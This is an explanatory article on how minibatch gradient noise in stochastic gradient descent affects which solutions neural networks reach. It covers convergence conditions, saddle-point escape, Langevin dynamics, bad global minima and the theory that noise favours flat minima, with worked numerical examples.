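# How gradient noise in stochastic training affects the predictability of learned solutions

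## Gradient noise and what it means to predict a trained network

Gradient noise is the random error introduced when each step of training a neural network uses a small random sample of the data instead of all of it. Nearly every modern network is trained this way because a computer can rarely hold or process a whole training set at once. As a result, two people who train the same network on the same data will usually get different trained networks, unless they also fix every random choice the training program makes. Researchers disagree about how much those differences matter and how much the noise itself affects which network training produces.

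### Loss, gradient and update

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. The function depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and θ is the full list of them. The loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the network's output fits the right answer for training example i, and L(θ) is the average loss over all N examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of L with respect to each parameter. Taking a small step against the gradient lowers the average loss.

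Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full gradient with an estimate. At each step it draws a random minibatch of B examples, averages their gradients to get g_B(θ), and applies the update

θ_new = θ_old − η g_B(θ_old),

where η is the learning rate. Gradient noise is the difference g_B(θ) − ∇L(θ).

A model with a single parameter θ that outputs θ for every input is simple enough to work through by hand. If the correct outputs for four training examples are 7, 5, 1 and −1, and the loss on each is half the squared error, the gradient for an example with correct output y is θ − y. At θ = 5, the four gradients are −2, 0, 4 and 6, which average 2. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a full-gradient step moves θ to 4.8, towards the best value of 3. A step on a minibatch of one example moves θ to 5.2 (away from the best value), 5.0 (no change), 4.6 or 4.4 with equal probability.

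| Minibatch | Possible gradients, equally likely | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | −2, 0, 4, 6 | 2 | 10 |
| B = 2, two different examples | −1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 3.33 |
| B = 2, repeats allowed | −2, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 2 | 5 |
| B = 4, all examples | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The mean of the sampled gradients equals the full gradient in every row, so sampling changes only how widely they scatter around it.

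With many parameters, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, which describes how strongly the noise pushes each parameter and how the pushes on different parameters are correlated. Let Σ(θ) be the average of (gᵢ − ∇L)(gᵢ − ∇L)ᵀ over all examples, where gᵢ is the gradient of example i. If SGD samples with replacement, so an example can appear twice in a minibatch, the noise has covariance Σ(θ)/B. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) starts from this standard result. In the example, the covariance is 10/2 = 5. Sampling without replacement multiplies it by (N − B)/(N − 1), which is 2/3 here and gives 3.33. For 50,000 training images and minibatches of 512, this correction is about one per cent. In *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) derive an equivalent formula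 and point out that batch size scales the covariance equally in every direction, so doubling B halves it without changing the noise's shape.

The formula describes a single step. Training programs usually shuffle the dataset at the start of each pass and then work through it batch by batch, as Hyland and Tople (2019) do in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. This links the errors within a pass. If the first minibatch above contains the gradients −2 and 0, the next must contain 4 and 6, and the two minibatches' errors of −3 and +3 would cancel exactly if θ stayed the same between steps.

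In the one-parameter example, the variance is unusual in staying at 10 for every value of θ, because changing θ shifts all four gradients equally. Suppose instead that the model multiplies its input x by θ, and that the correct output is always 2x. The gradient is then x²(θ − 2), so the variance across examples shrinks as θ approaches 2 and is zero at θ = 2. Ziyin and colleagues show more generally that if no example can have a negative loss and the average loss is zero, then every example's loss is at its minimum, so every gradient is zero and there is no noise. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) makes explicit that the random choice of examples does not depend on θ, although the resulting gradient noise does.

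Noise also differs by direction. A first-layer weight attached to a pixel that is black (value zero) in every training image receives a zero gradient from every example, so it has no gradient noise, while neighbouring weights may have a lot. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) call this unevenness extreme in deep networks. Much of the argument that noise favours certain solutions depends on this unevenness, because noise of equal strength in all directions would not favour any of them.

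### What else a seed controls

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It may fix the minibatch order along with other sources of randomness, which Summers and Dinneen (2021) list in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*: the initial weights, data augmentation and dropout. Data augmentation alters each training example at random, for instance by flipping an image left to right, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Some researchers also inject label noise by perturbing the correct labels afresh as training proceeds. Huang and Deng distinguish this from a dataset with wrong labels that stay fixed. Fixed errors are part of the training objective, whereas fresh perturbations can keep the gradients random even where the loss on the clean labels is zero.

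Hardware adds randomness that fixing the random seed does not remove. Graphics processors run many calculations in parallel and round the results slightly differently from one run to the next. Summers and Dinneen measured a change of 0.003% in the output of one operation. Users of the software library they tested can turn this effect off, but doing so reduces speed by about 15%. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), networks trained with every other random choice held fixed still differed in their predictions, and only runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) ended with identical weights.

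Setting the batch size B equal to the training set size N separates gradient noise from everything else on this list. It removes minibatch noise but leaves random initialization, dropout, augmentation, injected label noise and rounding.

Most experiments with seeds do not separate the effect of gradient noise from that of the initial weights. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained 18,600 networks, 100 seeds for each of 186 combinations of model and task, and each seed set both the initial weights and the data order. *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of 45 new training runs of small language models, has the same design. These experiments measure how much a training recipe's results vary, but they cannot attribute the variation to gradient noise. Some studies do vary one factor at a time. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language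 Model Pretraining* (2026) examined how different kinds of text contribute to training, and found somewhat more variation among language models that differed only in data order than among those that differed only in initial weights. That comparison rests on a few runs and does not cover what the finished models do.

Summers and Dinneen separated the sources of randomness most carefully, using a 14-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each source, they trained 100 networks with all the others held fixed. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.25 percentage points when only the data order varied, 0.23 for initial weights, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for hardware arithmetic. When all four varied together, it was 0.26, whereas independent, additive effects would have given about 0.47. The effects evidently do not add up,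 so it makes little sense to attribute a share of the spread to gradient noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports the same pattern for long training, where varying only the initial weights produced a standard deviation of 0.158 points, against 0.160 when everything varied. With very short training the gap was wider, at 0.38 against 0.45.

Experiments that vary the data order can only show whether the particular draw of gradient noise matters, because fixing the order gives every run the same sequence of minibatches without removing the noise. To learn whether the presence of noise matters, one has to compare small minibatches with large ones or with the full dataset. Its presence could matter a lot even if the draw hardly does, because noise could push every run towards the same kind of solution.

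### Many solutions, and four ways to agree

Gradient noise can influence which solution training reaches only if there is more than one. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, explains that networks in practice often have far more parameters than training examples. Researchers call such networks overparameterised. Each example imposes roughly one condition on the parameters, so when there are more parameters than examples, many settings can satisfy all the conditions.

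Suppose a model has the output θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if a photograph contains a cow and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ is the same for grass. In the training photographs, cows and grass always appear together or not at all, and the correct output is 2 when they appear and 0 when they don't. Every setting with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 fits the training data perfectly. These settings form a line, which is a simple example of a manifold of minima, a connected set of parameter settings that all reach the same lowest loss. The setting (2, 0) relies only on the cow, (0, 2) only on the grass, and (1, 1) on both.

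In this model, every example's gradient changes θ₁ and θ₂ by the same amount, so neither the full gradient nor the noise can change the difference between them. The starting values therefore determine which point training reaches. Vardi reports the general result for linear regression, that training with very small steps converges to the perfect fit nearest the starting point, and that this extends to SGD. This is an example of implicit bias, a preference among equally good solutions that comes from the training algorithm rather than the objective. The argument no longer applies to deep networks, because they multiply parameters together from layer to layer, and noise may then move the parameters along the manifold.

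Deep networks also have different minima that compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, produces one such minimum from another, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. The distance between two networks' weights is therefore a poor guide to whether the networks behave differently.

A better question is at which level two runs agree. The weakest level is the loss, which is the same at every point on the cow-and-grass line. The next level is predictions on familiar data, meaning new inputs of the kind seen in training. The three settings agree there too, as long as cows stay on grass, but real networks often do not. Summers and Dinneen trained a classifier that scored about 90% in each run, yet two runs gave different answers on about 10.7% of the test images. Two such networks can disagree only where at least one of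 them is wrong, so they could disagree on at most about 20% of the images.

Runs may also agree or differ in their internal computation, meaning how they reach an answer. Researchers usually compare internal layers with a similarity score, which may measure how similarly two networks arrange the same set of inputs. The last level is behaviour out of distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from the training inputs. For a cow on a beach, the three settings output 2, 0 and 1. Inspecting the parameters would have revealed this difference, but checking the training loss or the predictions on familiar photographs would not. Inspection is much harder in a real network, and two networks with different internals may still behave alike on every input anyone tests.

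### Spread is not the same as unpredictability

Run-to-run spread is how much a measured property varies across runs of the same training recipe with different seeds. Forecastability is how accurately someone can predict that property before training, from theory or from earlier runs. Low spread and high forecastability often occur together, but they don't have to.

A training outcome can be regular even when it is contrary to accepted theory. Belkin and colleagues found that once a network is large enough to fit its training set perfectly, adding more parameters can make the test error fall again. This second descent is a systematic trend as networks grow, not an accident of certain seeds. The conventional view in machine learning, as Vardi recounts it, was that a network with too many parameters would memorise its training data and do badly on new data.

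In the opposite case, outcomes vary widely but their probabilities are known. Hyland and Tople trained thousands of simple classifiers whose loss has a single minimum and recorded the final weights under different seeds. Nobody could predict the next run's weights, but a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional bell curve, described their distribution across runs well. It did not fit the weights of neural networks, which fell into several clusters.

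Predicting rare outcomes from earlier runs requires many runs, but Coakley and Gundersen note that most studies use between three and ten seeds. If a training recipe produces a bad network one time in twenty, the chance of seeing no bad networks is about 60% with ten runs and less than 1% with a hundred. Coakley and Gundersen's results suggest that this matters in practice for some tasks. Of 94 sets of runs on time-series forecasting, 59 departed measurably from a bell curve, often with long tails, whereas results for image classifiers were much closer to one.

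Path dependence is how much a trained model's behaviour depends on the details and order of its training. Differences between runs with different random seeds are one sign of it, but changing the order of deliberately chosen training stages could also reveal it, even if the seed made no difference.

An effective goal is the outcome that a system competently brings about across situations, including ones where that outcome conflicts with the trained objective. For example, a robot might learn to leave buildings in which a green lamp always hangs over the exit. If the lamp is then moved, the robot may go to the exit or, just as skilfully, to the lamp. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation deliberately create conflicts of this kind. A robot that blunders about in the new building shows a lack of skill and no effective goal. Differences in effective goals between training runs show up in behaviour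 out of distribution, so a small spread in test accuracy is weak evidence that the runs share an effective goal.

Researchers hold three broad views of what gradient noise does. The first is that noise steers training toward particular kinds of solutions, either by making some minima harder to stay in than others or by slowly moving the parameters along a manifold of minima. Many who hold this view model SGD as a continuous random motion. The second is that noise is incidental, and that the data, the architecture and the full gradient determine which function a network learns, with or without minibatches. The third is that noise makes runs diverge from one another, so that identical recipes produce networks with similar losses but different behaviour. The first and third views could both be true, since noise could make one broad class of solutions more likely and still scatter individual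 runs within it.

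## When noisy training reaches a low loss

All three views assume that noisy training ends at a low loss. Mathematicians have proved that it does under several sets of conditions, which differ mostly in how the noise must behave. Some proofs require the noise to fade, while others require it to keep moving the parameters in every direction.

### Shrinking the steps

In the earlier one-parameter example, the correct outputs are 7, 5, 1 and −1, and the best θ is 3. SGD with a constant learning rate never settles at that value. With η = 0.1 and one example per minibatch, each step removes a tenth of the distance to 3 and adds noise. The two effects balance when the variance of θ is ησ²/(2 − η), or about 0.53, where σ² = 10 is the variance of the gradient noise. θ therefore fluctuates around 3 with a typical error of about 0.73.

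Robbins and Monro, who founded the study of such methods in 1951, let the step size shrink as training goes on. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, give the classical conditions on the step sizes η₁, η₂, … as

Σ ηₙ = ∞ and Σ ηₙ² < ∞.

The first condition lets the parameters move as far as they need to. The second limits the accumulated noise, because a step of size ηₙ adds noise with a variance proportional to ηₙ².

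Setting ηₙ = 1/n satisfies both conditions. In the example, θ is then the average of all outputs drawn so far, so it approaches 3, with a typical error of 0.1 after 1,000 steps. Setting ηₙ = 1/n² violates the first condition, because the steps add up to only about 1.64. The first step moves θ to the first output SGD draws, and all later steps together remove only half of the remaining distance to 3. If the first output is 7, θ ends up at 5 on average, however long training continues. A constant step size violates the second condition, with the result described above. That condition is somewhat stricter than this example requires, because θ would also settle with steps of 1/√n, but more slowly.

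Neural network losses are non-convex, which means they can have many separate valleys and ridges. According to Azizian and colleagues, later mathematicians extended the convergence proofs to such losses and showed that, except in degenerate cases, SGD with shrinking steps ends at a local minimum. These results give no upper bound on how long that takes. They also don't cover SGD with a constant learning rate, which keeps moving and spends most of its time near points where the gradient is zero.

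### Getting past saddle points

A point with zero gradient may be a saddle point, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, like the top of a mountain pass. The function f(x, y) = (x² − y²)/2 has one at (0, 0). Its gradient is (x, −y), so with a learning rate of η = 0.1 each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.1. If y starts at exactly zero, gradient descent converges to the saddle. If y starts at 10⁻⁶, it reaches 1 after about 145 steps, and starting a thousand times closer to zero adds only about 72 more. Starting at y = −10⁻⁶ gives the mirror image of this path. The sign of the first tiny perturbation therefore determines on which side of the saddle training continues, so two runs can diverge there.

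*Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a formal guarantee of this behaviour. The proof assumes that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue at every saddle point or local maximum, so that the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. This is called the strict saddle property. The proof also assumes that the loss is bounded and smooth and that the gradient noise is bounded. The algorithm adds a random vector of length one to each stochastic gradient. If the learning rate η is small enough, it gets within roughly √η of some local minimum after roughly 1/η² steps, ignoring logarithms and constants that depend on the problem.

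Those constants include the number of parameters, d. According to *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017), the number of steps grows at least as fast as d⁴, which is 10²⁴ for a network with a million parameters. The paper's method reduces this factor to (log d)⁴, or about 36,000 for the same network. It follows the full gradient and adds a small random nudge when the gradient is nearly zero. The nudge is very unlikely to land in the thin band of points around the saddle from which gradient descent gets stuck (the line y = 0 in the example). The method finds a point where the gradient is at most ε and no direction curves steeply downwards, in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the result to stochastic gradients, which require about 1/ε⁴ steps.

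In all three results, the algorithm adds noise deliberately. Ge and colleagues note that minibatch noise can be enough by itself if it has appreciable variance in every direction, but it often doesn't. In the cow-and-grass model, for example, minibatch noise never changes the difference between θ₁ and θ₂.

Gradient descent can also leave saddles without noise, so noise mainly makes the escape faster. From a random starting point, gradient descent almost never hits the line y = 0 exactly, and Lee and colleagues proved that it avoids strict saddles in the long run. But in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) found fairly ordinary functions and starting distributions for which plain gradient descent takes exponentially many steps, while the perturbed version takes only polynomially many.

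The strict saddle property may fail in deep networks. Huang and Deng point out that networks with more than three layers can have saddle points with no direction of negative curvature. Replacing −y²/2 with −y⁴/4 in the example flattens the slope near y = 0 so much that gradient descent from y = 10⁻⁶ needs about five trillion steps to reach y = 1, instead of 145.

A local minimum may have a higher loss than the global minimum. Jin and colleagues list several problems in which every local minimum is also a global one, including matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a table) and certain kinds of neural network. Huang and Deng describe a similar result for deep linear networks, which apply no nonlinear function between layers, but it holds only for squared-error loss.

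### Climbing out of a bad valley

When local minima do differ in quality, the parameters may have to pass through regions of higher loss to reach the best one. Simulated annealing adds strong random motion at first so that the parameters can cross these regions, then gradually weakens it so that they settle.

Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, studied a relative of this method that keeps the strength of the random motion fixed. Its update is

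θ_new = θ_old − η g_B(θ_old) + √(2η/β) ξ,

where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions and β is the inverse temperature, so a larger β means weaker noise. With small steps, accurate gradients and enough time, the probability of finding the parameters near θ becomes roughly proportional to e^(−βL(θ)), wherever training started. Physicists know this as the Gibbs distribution. It favours low loss, and more strongly so at large β.

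Noise weak enough to favour the better of two valleys reliably can be far too weak to reach it in a reasonable time. Suppose that two equally wide valleys have floors at losses of 0 and 0.1, and that the barrier between them rises 0.5 above the higher floor. At β = 10, the better valley is only 2.7 times as likely as the worse one. With weaker noise, at β = 100, it is about 22,000 times as likely. But the time needed to leave the worse valley grows like e^(0.5β), which rises from about 150 to 5 × 10²¹ between those two values of β.

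Large networks make this worse. In a bowl-shaped valley, each parameter's random motion adds 1/(2β) to the average loss. With a million parameters, keeping the average loss within 0.01 of the minimum requires β to be at least 5 × 10⁷, and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with β.

Raginsky and colleagues' theorem assumes a smooth loss whose gradient, far from the origin, pulls the parameters back. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can ensure this pull. The number of steps needed depends on the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the random motion becomes independent of its starting point. Their general estimate of the time this takes is exponential in both β and d. They hope that special structure in a problem can remove the dependence on d, but the exponential dependence on β is unavoidable when there are several minima. *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics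 Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (2017) improves the overall rate, which still depends on the spectral gap.

This guarantee relies on injected noise for exploration and treats gradient noise from minibatches as an error that the user should keep small. Raginsky and colleagues suggest minibatches of at least (log(1/ε)/ε)⁴ examples, where ε sets the accuracy. Taken literally, this formula would require about 280,000 examples in each minibatch for ε = 0.1.

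Azizian and colleagues obtained a comparable result for SGD itself, with a constant learning rate η and no added noise. The expected number of steps to reach the lowest minimum is approximately e^(E/η), where E depends on the starting point, the shape of the loss and the noise. They prove upper and lower bounds that match to leading order when η is small. Halving the learning rate therefore squares the expected number of steps, for example from 22,000 to roughly 500 million. For Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, E is inversely proportional to the noise variance, so doubling the batch size, which halves the variance, would have the same effect.

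The test function had two variables and three minima in a row. Training began near the middle one, with the global minimum on one side and a second local minimum on the other. The average time to reach the global minimum depended on the climb out of the second local minimum, rather than on the barrier between the start and the global minimum. Some runs fell into the second local minimum first and took so long to return that they dominated the average. In 500 runs at each of several learning rates, the average time closely followed the predicted exponential.

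If every local minimum is global, then E = 0 and the time is no longer exponential in 1/η. Azizian and colleagues cite proofs that some neural networks have this property. However, the main form of their theorem also requires noise in every direction at every point. Minibatch sampling cannot produce such noise when parameters outnumber training examples, because the gradients of N examples vary around their average in at most N − 1 directions.

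### Noise that vanishes at zero loss

Shrinking steps are unnecessary when a network can fit every training example (called interpolation), because gradient noise then fades as the loss approaches zero. The earlier model with output θx and correct output 2x is an example. If x is 1 or 2 with equal probability and η = 0.1, each step multiplies the error θ − 2 by 0.9 when SGD draws x = 1 and by 0.6 when it draws x = 2. After 100 steps with equal numbers of each, the error is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its original size, whereas the same learning rate left a permanent error of about 0.73 in the example with conflicting outputs.

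The general argument uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. When the lowest possible loss is zero, the condition is

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2μL(θ)

for some constant μ > 0. It means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is small, which rules out saddle points and bad local minima. It does not require a single best solution. In the cow-and-grass model, if half the photographs contain cows and each loss is half the squared error, the condition holds with μ = 1 even though the minima form a line.

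Suppose also that no example has a negative loss and that the curvature of each example's loss is at most M. A function of this kind cannot be steep where it is nearly zero, or it would soon drop below zero. More precisely, ‖gᵢ‖² ≤ 2Mℓᵢ, so the average squared length of a minibatch gradient is at most 2ML. One step of SGD then gives

E[L(θ_new)] ≤ L − η‖∇L‖² + ½Mη² E‖g_B‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²M²)L.

The term −2ημ is the progress from following the slope, and η²M² is an upper bound on the increase in loss due to the size of the random step. Both multiply L, so the effect of noise shrinks as the loss falls. With a constant learning rate of η = μ/M², the expected loss is multiplied by at most 1 − μ²/M² at every step. No learning rate schedule is needed, and the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required.

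This argument applies to a real network only if the network satisfies the PL condition. The condition implies that every local minimum is global, which Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) call unrealistic in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*. However, a proof only needs the inequality to hold for the weights that training passes through. Azizian and colleagues cite several proofs that overparameterised networks reach a global minimum from suitable random starting weights, but note that these typically require special structure, such as a width that grows with the square of the number of training examples. For 50,000 images, each layer would need billions of units, up to a constant factor, so such proofs do not directly cover the networks people train.

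Interpolation also removes the noise that might have moved training from one solution to another. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) point out in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that minibatch SGD started at any global minimum with zero loss stays there, however poorly the network performs on new data.

### Training that ends in the wrong place

Ziyin and colleagues constructed a case in which SGD converges to a maximum. The loss on each example is xw²/2, where w is the only parameter and x is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average loss is −w²/4, so the maximum is at w = 0, and full-gradient descent moves away from it. With η = 1, drawing x = 1 sets w to zero permanently, while drawing x = −2 triples it. After ten steps, w is still nonzero in only about one run in a thousand. In those runs it has grown by a factor of 59,049, enough to increase the average of w over all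 runs, so a proof based on averages can fail to reveal that SGD almost always converges to the maximum.

The effect also occurs when no step lands exactly on zero. With η = 0.8, the two draws multiply w by 0.2 and 2.6. One of each multiplies w by 0.52, so w shrinks in the long run. When η is below 0.5, this combined factor is above 1, and SGD escapes. Ge and colleagues' guarantee does not apply here because the noise disappears at w = 0 and grows without limit as w moves away from 0.

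Ziyin and colleagues found similar behaviour in a network with two weights. Training reached the global minima, at a loss of 2.25, when the learning rate was 0.001, but all 1,000 runs ended at a saddle point with a loss of 2.5 when it was 0.1. They acknowledge that these are toy examples, far from practice, and leave open whether large networks ever fail this way.

A second kind of failure is more relevant to real networks because it doesn't show up in the training loss. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained image classifiers on several altered copies of each training image, all with random labels, then continued training on the original images with the correct labels. In most cases plain SGD fit every correct label, as it does from random initial weights, but the resulting networks did much worse on new images.

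Liu and colleagues also tested three common additions to SGD: weight decay, data augmentation and momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was above 99.9% in every row.

| Training on the correct labels | Random initial weights | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
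| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Plain SGD still had noise from minibatches of 128 images, but it stayed close to the bad starting weights, which had been fitted to random labels. It moved a distance of 0.21 relative to the size of the final weights, compared with 0.95 when it started from random weights. It seems to have changed the weights just enough to fit the correct labels.

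Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization, which deliberately favours simpler models through methods such as weight decay and augmentation, explains much of what others attribute to SGD. The momentum result fits this conclusion less well, because momentum closed almost the whole gap by itself without changing the training objective. At their setting, momentum makes steps in a steady direction about ten times longer, so it may have acted like a higher learning rate. They mention that very large learning rates might let plain SGD escape, but they kept to standard schedules to separate the two explanations.

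Huang and Deng describe a proof by Nguyen that, in sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear activations, all the global minima form one connected set. In such a network, a path along which the training loss never rises could lead from a classifier that does well on new images to one that does badly. Reaching the lowest loss therefore does not determine which of these classifiers training produces.

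## The view that noise favours wide minima

If good and bad classifiers can have the same training loss, something else must explain why SGD usually finds a good one. One proposal is that gradient noise pushes the parameters out of sharp minima, where the loss rises steeply, and leaves them in flat (or wide) ones. Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the curvature in the steepest direction) or its trace (the sum of the curvatures in all directions). Flatness might help on new data because the loss there has a slightly different shape. If the best parameters shift by δ in a direction with curvature a, the loss at the old position rises by about aδ²/2.

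Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for flat minima in the 1990s. Interest revived in 2016, when Nitish Keskar and colleagues linked the poorer results of large-minibatch training on new data to sharp minima. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2020) cites later experiments, including those of Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues, in which larger learning rates and smaller minibatches led SGD to flatter minima and better results on new data.

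Changing the batch size can change the number of training steps as well as the noise. With 50,000 training images, one pass takes 500 steps with minibatches of 100 but only 10 with minibatches of 5,000. Unless the experimenter also lengthens training, the large-batch network's weights have far fewer chances to move. The argument that noise favours flat minima therefore depends on a theory of what the noise itself does.

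### SGD as a continuous random motion

In one step, SGD moves the parameters by −η∇L plus a random displacement with covariance η²Σ/B. Suppose that each step takes η units of time. One unit of time then contains 1/η steps, and if their random displacements are independent, they add up to a covariance of ηΣ/B. For small η, the path resembles a solution of the stochastic differential equation

dθ = −∇L dt + √(ηΣ/B) dW,

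where dW is a Gaussian random increment with variance dt in each direction.

The ratio η/B acts like a temperature. In the Langevin method described earlier, the random motion has variance 2/β per unit of time in every direction, where β is the inverse temperature. If gradient noise had the same variance σ² in every direction, SGD would match that method at temperature 1/β = ησ²/(2B). Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size would leave this temperature unchanged. Huang and Deng note that momentum m multiplies the temperature by 1/(1 − m), which is tenfold for m = 0.9. They also note that the analogy fails for very large minibatches, where the effects of finite step size outweigh the noise.

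For a single parameter with loss L = aθ²/2 and per-example noise variance s², the equation becomes dθ = −aθ dt + √(ηs²/B) dW. The slope shrinks the variance V of θ at a rate of 2aV, while the noise adds ηs²/B per unit of time. The two balance at

V = ηs²/(2aB).

In the earlier example with conflicting outputs (a = 1, s² = 10, η = 0.1, B = 1), the continuous model gives 0.50, close to the exact value of 0.53. The exact formula for discrete steps is V = ηs²/(aB(2 − ηa)). It gives twice the continuous value when ηa = 1 and grows without limit as ηa approaches 2, while the continuous value stays finite. The continuous model is therefore accurate only when the learning rate is small compared with 1/a, and it does not show that when ηa exceeds 2, steps overshoot the minimum and end farther from it than they began.

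A sharper bowl confines θ more tightly, but the average excess loss is aV/2 = ηs²/(4B), which does not depend on a. If the noise is the same everywhere, flat minima are favoured only because they occupy more volume. Under the Gibbs distribution, the probability of a minimum is proportional to 1/√a for each direction. A minimum that is four times as sharp in one direction is half as likely, and one that is four times as sharp in ten directions is about a thousandth as likely. In *Theory of Deep Learning IIb*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018) conjectured that SGD, like the Langevin equation, concentrates in this way on flat minima of large volume.

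### Noise that grows with curvature

The argument is stronger if sharp minima are also noisier. Suppose a model with one parameter, θ = ln(p/(1 − p)), predicts the label 1 with probability p, and its loss is the negative log of the probability it gives to the correct label. The gradient is p − 1 when the label is 1 and p when it is 0, and the curvature is p(1 − p) in both cases. If the labels really are 1 with probability p, the variance of the gradient is also p(1 − p), so the variance and the curvature are both 0.09 at p = 0.9.

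*Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives the general version, in which the covariance of the gradients equals the average Hessian for any loss of this logarithmic form, provided that the labels follow the model's own probabilities. The argument is that they almost do near the end of training. Setting s² = a in the formula above gives V = η/(2B), so θ now spreads equally far in sharp and flat bowls. The average excess loss is ηa/(4B), so a minimum that is ten times as sharp has ten times the effective temperature.

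Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, object that training labels are fixed. If every label in the example is 1 and p = 0.9, every gradient is −0.1, so there is no noise, and even the average squared gradient is 0.01 instead of 0.09. The labels match the model's probabilities only at p = 1, which would require an infinite weight. Strict proportionality also fails when the loss is rescaled, because doubling the loss doubles the curvature but quadruples the noise variance.

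They propose instead that, under their approximations, noise covariance depends on the average of the squared curvature of individual examples, whereas the Hessian is the average of the curvature itself. To test this, they compared noise variance with curvature along up to 1,000 of the sharpest directions in single fully connected layers of trained networks. The variance was proportional to the curvature raised to a power γ, which was close to 1 for squared error and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that classifiers usually use. With γ = 1.4, a direction 100 times as sharp as another has about 630 times the noise variance. Their theory limits γ to between 1 and 2 if every example's loss curves upwards near the minimum.

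*When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that, in the model it analyses, noise variance in any direction is proportional to curvature, up to constant factors. There is thus good evidence that noise is stronger in sharper directions, even though the original derivation is not good. But Zhang and colleagues compared directions within one trained layer, and γ varied from layer to layer. An argument about which minimum SGD reaches requires comparing the noise at different minima, and their power law does not provide that comparison.

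### Escape over a barrier

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, made the best-known quantitative case for flat minima. They assumed that noise covariance is H/B, where H is the Hessian, and calculated how long SGD takes to leave a valley over the lowest point on its rim, which is a saddle. If the rim is ΔL above the floor, the average time is

τ = (2π/|b|) exp[(2BΔL/η)(r/a + (1 − r)/|b|)].

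Here a and b are the curvatures at the minimum and the saddle along the escape route, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. Because a appears in the exponent, a small difference in sharpness can greatly change the escape time.

Suppose two valleys have curvatures of 1 and 4 along the escape route, and the saddle between them is 0.1 above both floors and has a curvature of −1. With η = 0.1, B = 8 and r = ½, the exponent is 16 for the flat valley and 10 for the sharp one. SGD therefore stays in the flat valley about 400 times as long as in the sharp one, and in the long run is about 400 times as likely to be there. If the noise had the same strength everywhere, the ratio would be only √4 = 2. This is what Xie and colleagues mean when they conclude that SGD favours flat minima exponentially.

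Doubling the batch size in this example raises the long-run preference for flat minima from 400 to about 160,000. It also squares the exponential factor in each escape time, much as in Azizian and colleagues' result. On this account, large-batch training would still favour flat minima if it ran long enough, but the time required is impractically long.

Xie and colleagues timed 100 escapes at each of many settings, on a ten-dimensional test function and on two-layer networks of width ten trained on four small datasets. The logarithm of the escape rate changed in proportion to the inverse of the learning rate η, to the batch size B and to the inverse of sharpness, as the formula predicts. They varied sharpness by multiplying every parameter by √k inside the loss function, which multiplies the Hessian by k. Running SGD on the rescaled loss with learning rate η is mathematically the same as running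 it on the original with learning rate kη, so the sharpness experiment repeats the learning-rate test rather than comparing a sharp valley with a flat one in the same landscape.

The formula also implies very slow escapes at ordinary settings. With η = 0.1, B = 128, a barrier of 0.1, and curvatures of 10 and −10 at the minimum and the saddle, the exponential factor is about 10¹¹. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, criticise barrier-crossing theories for predicting such slow escapes, because SGD can leave sharp minima within a few steps.

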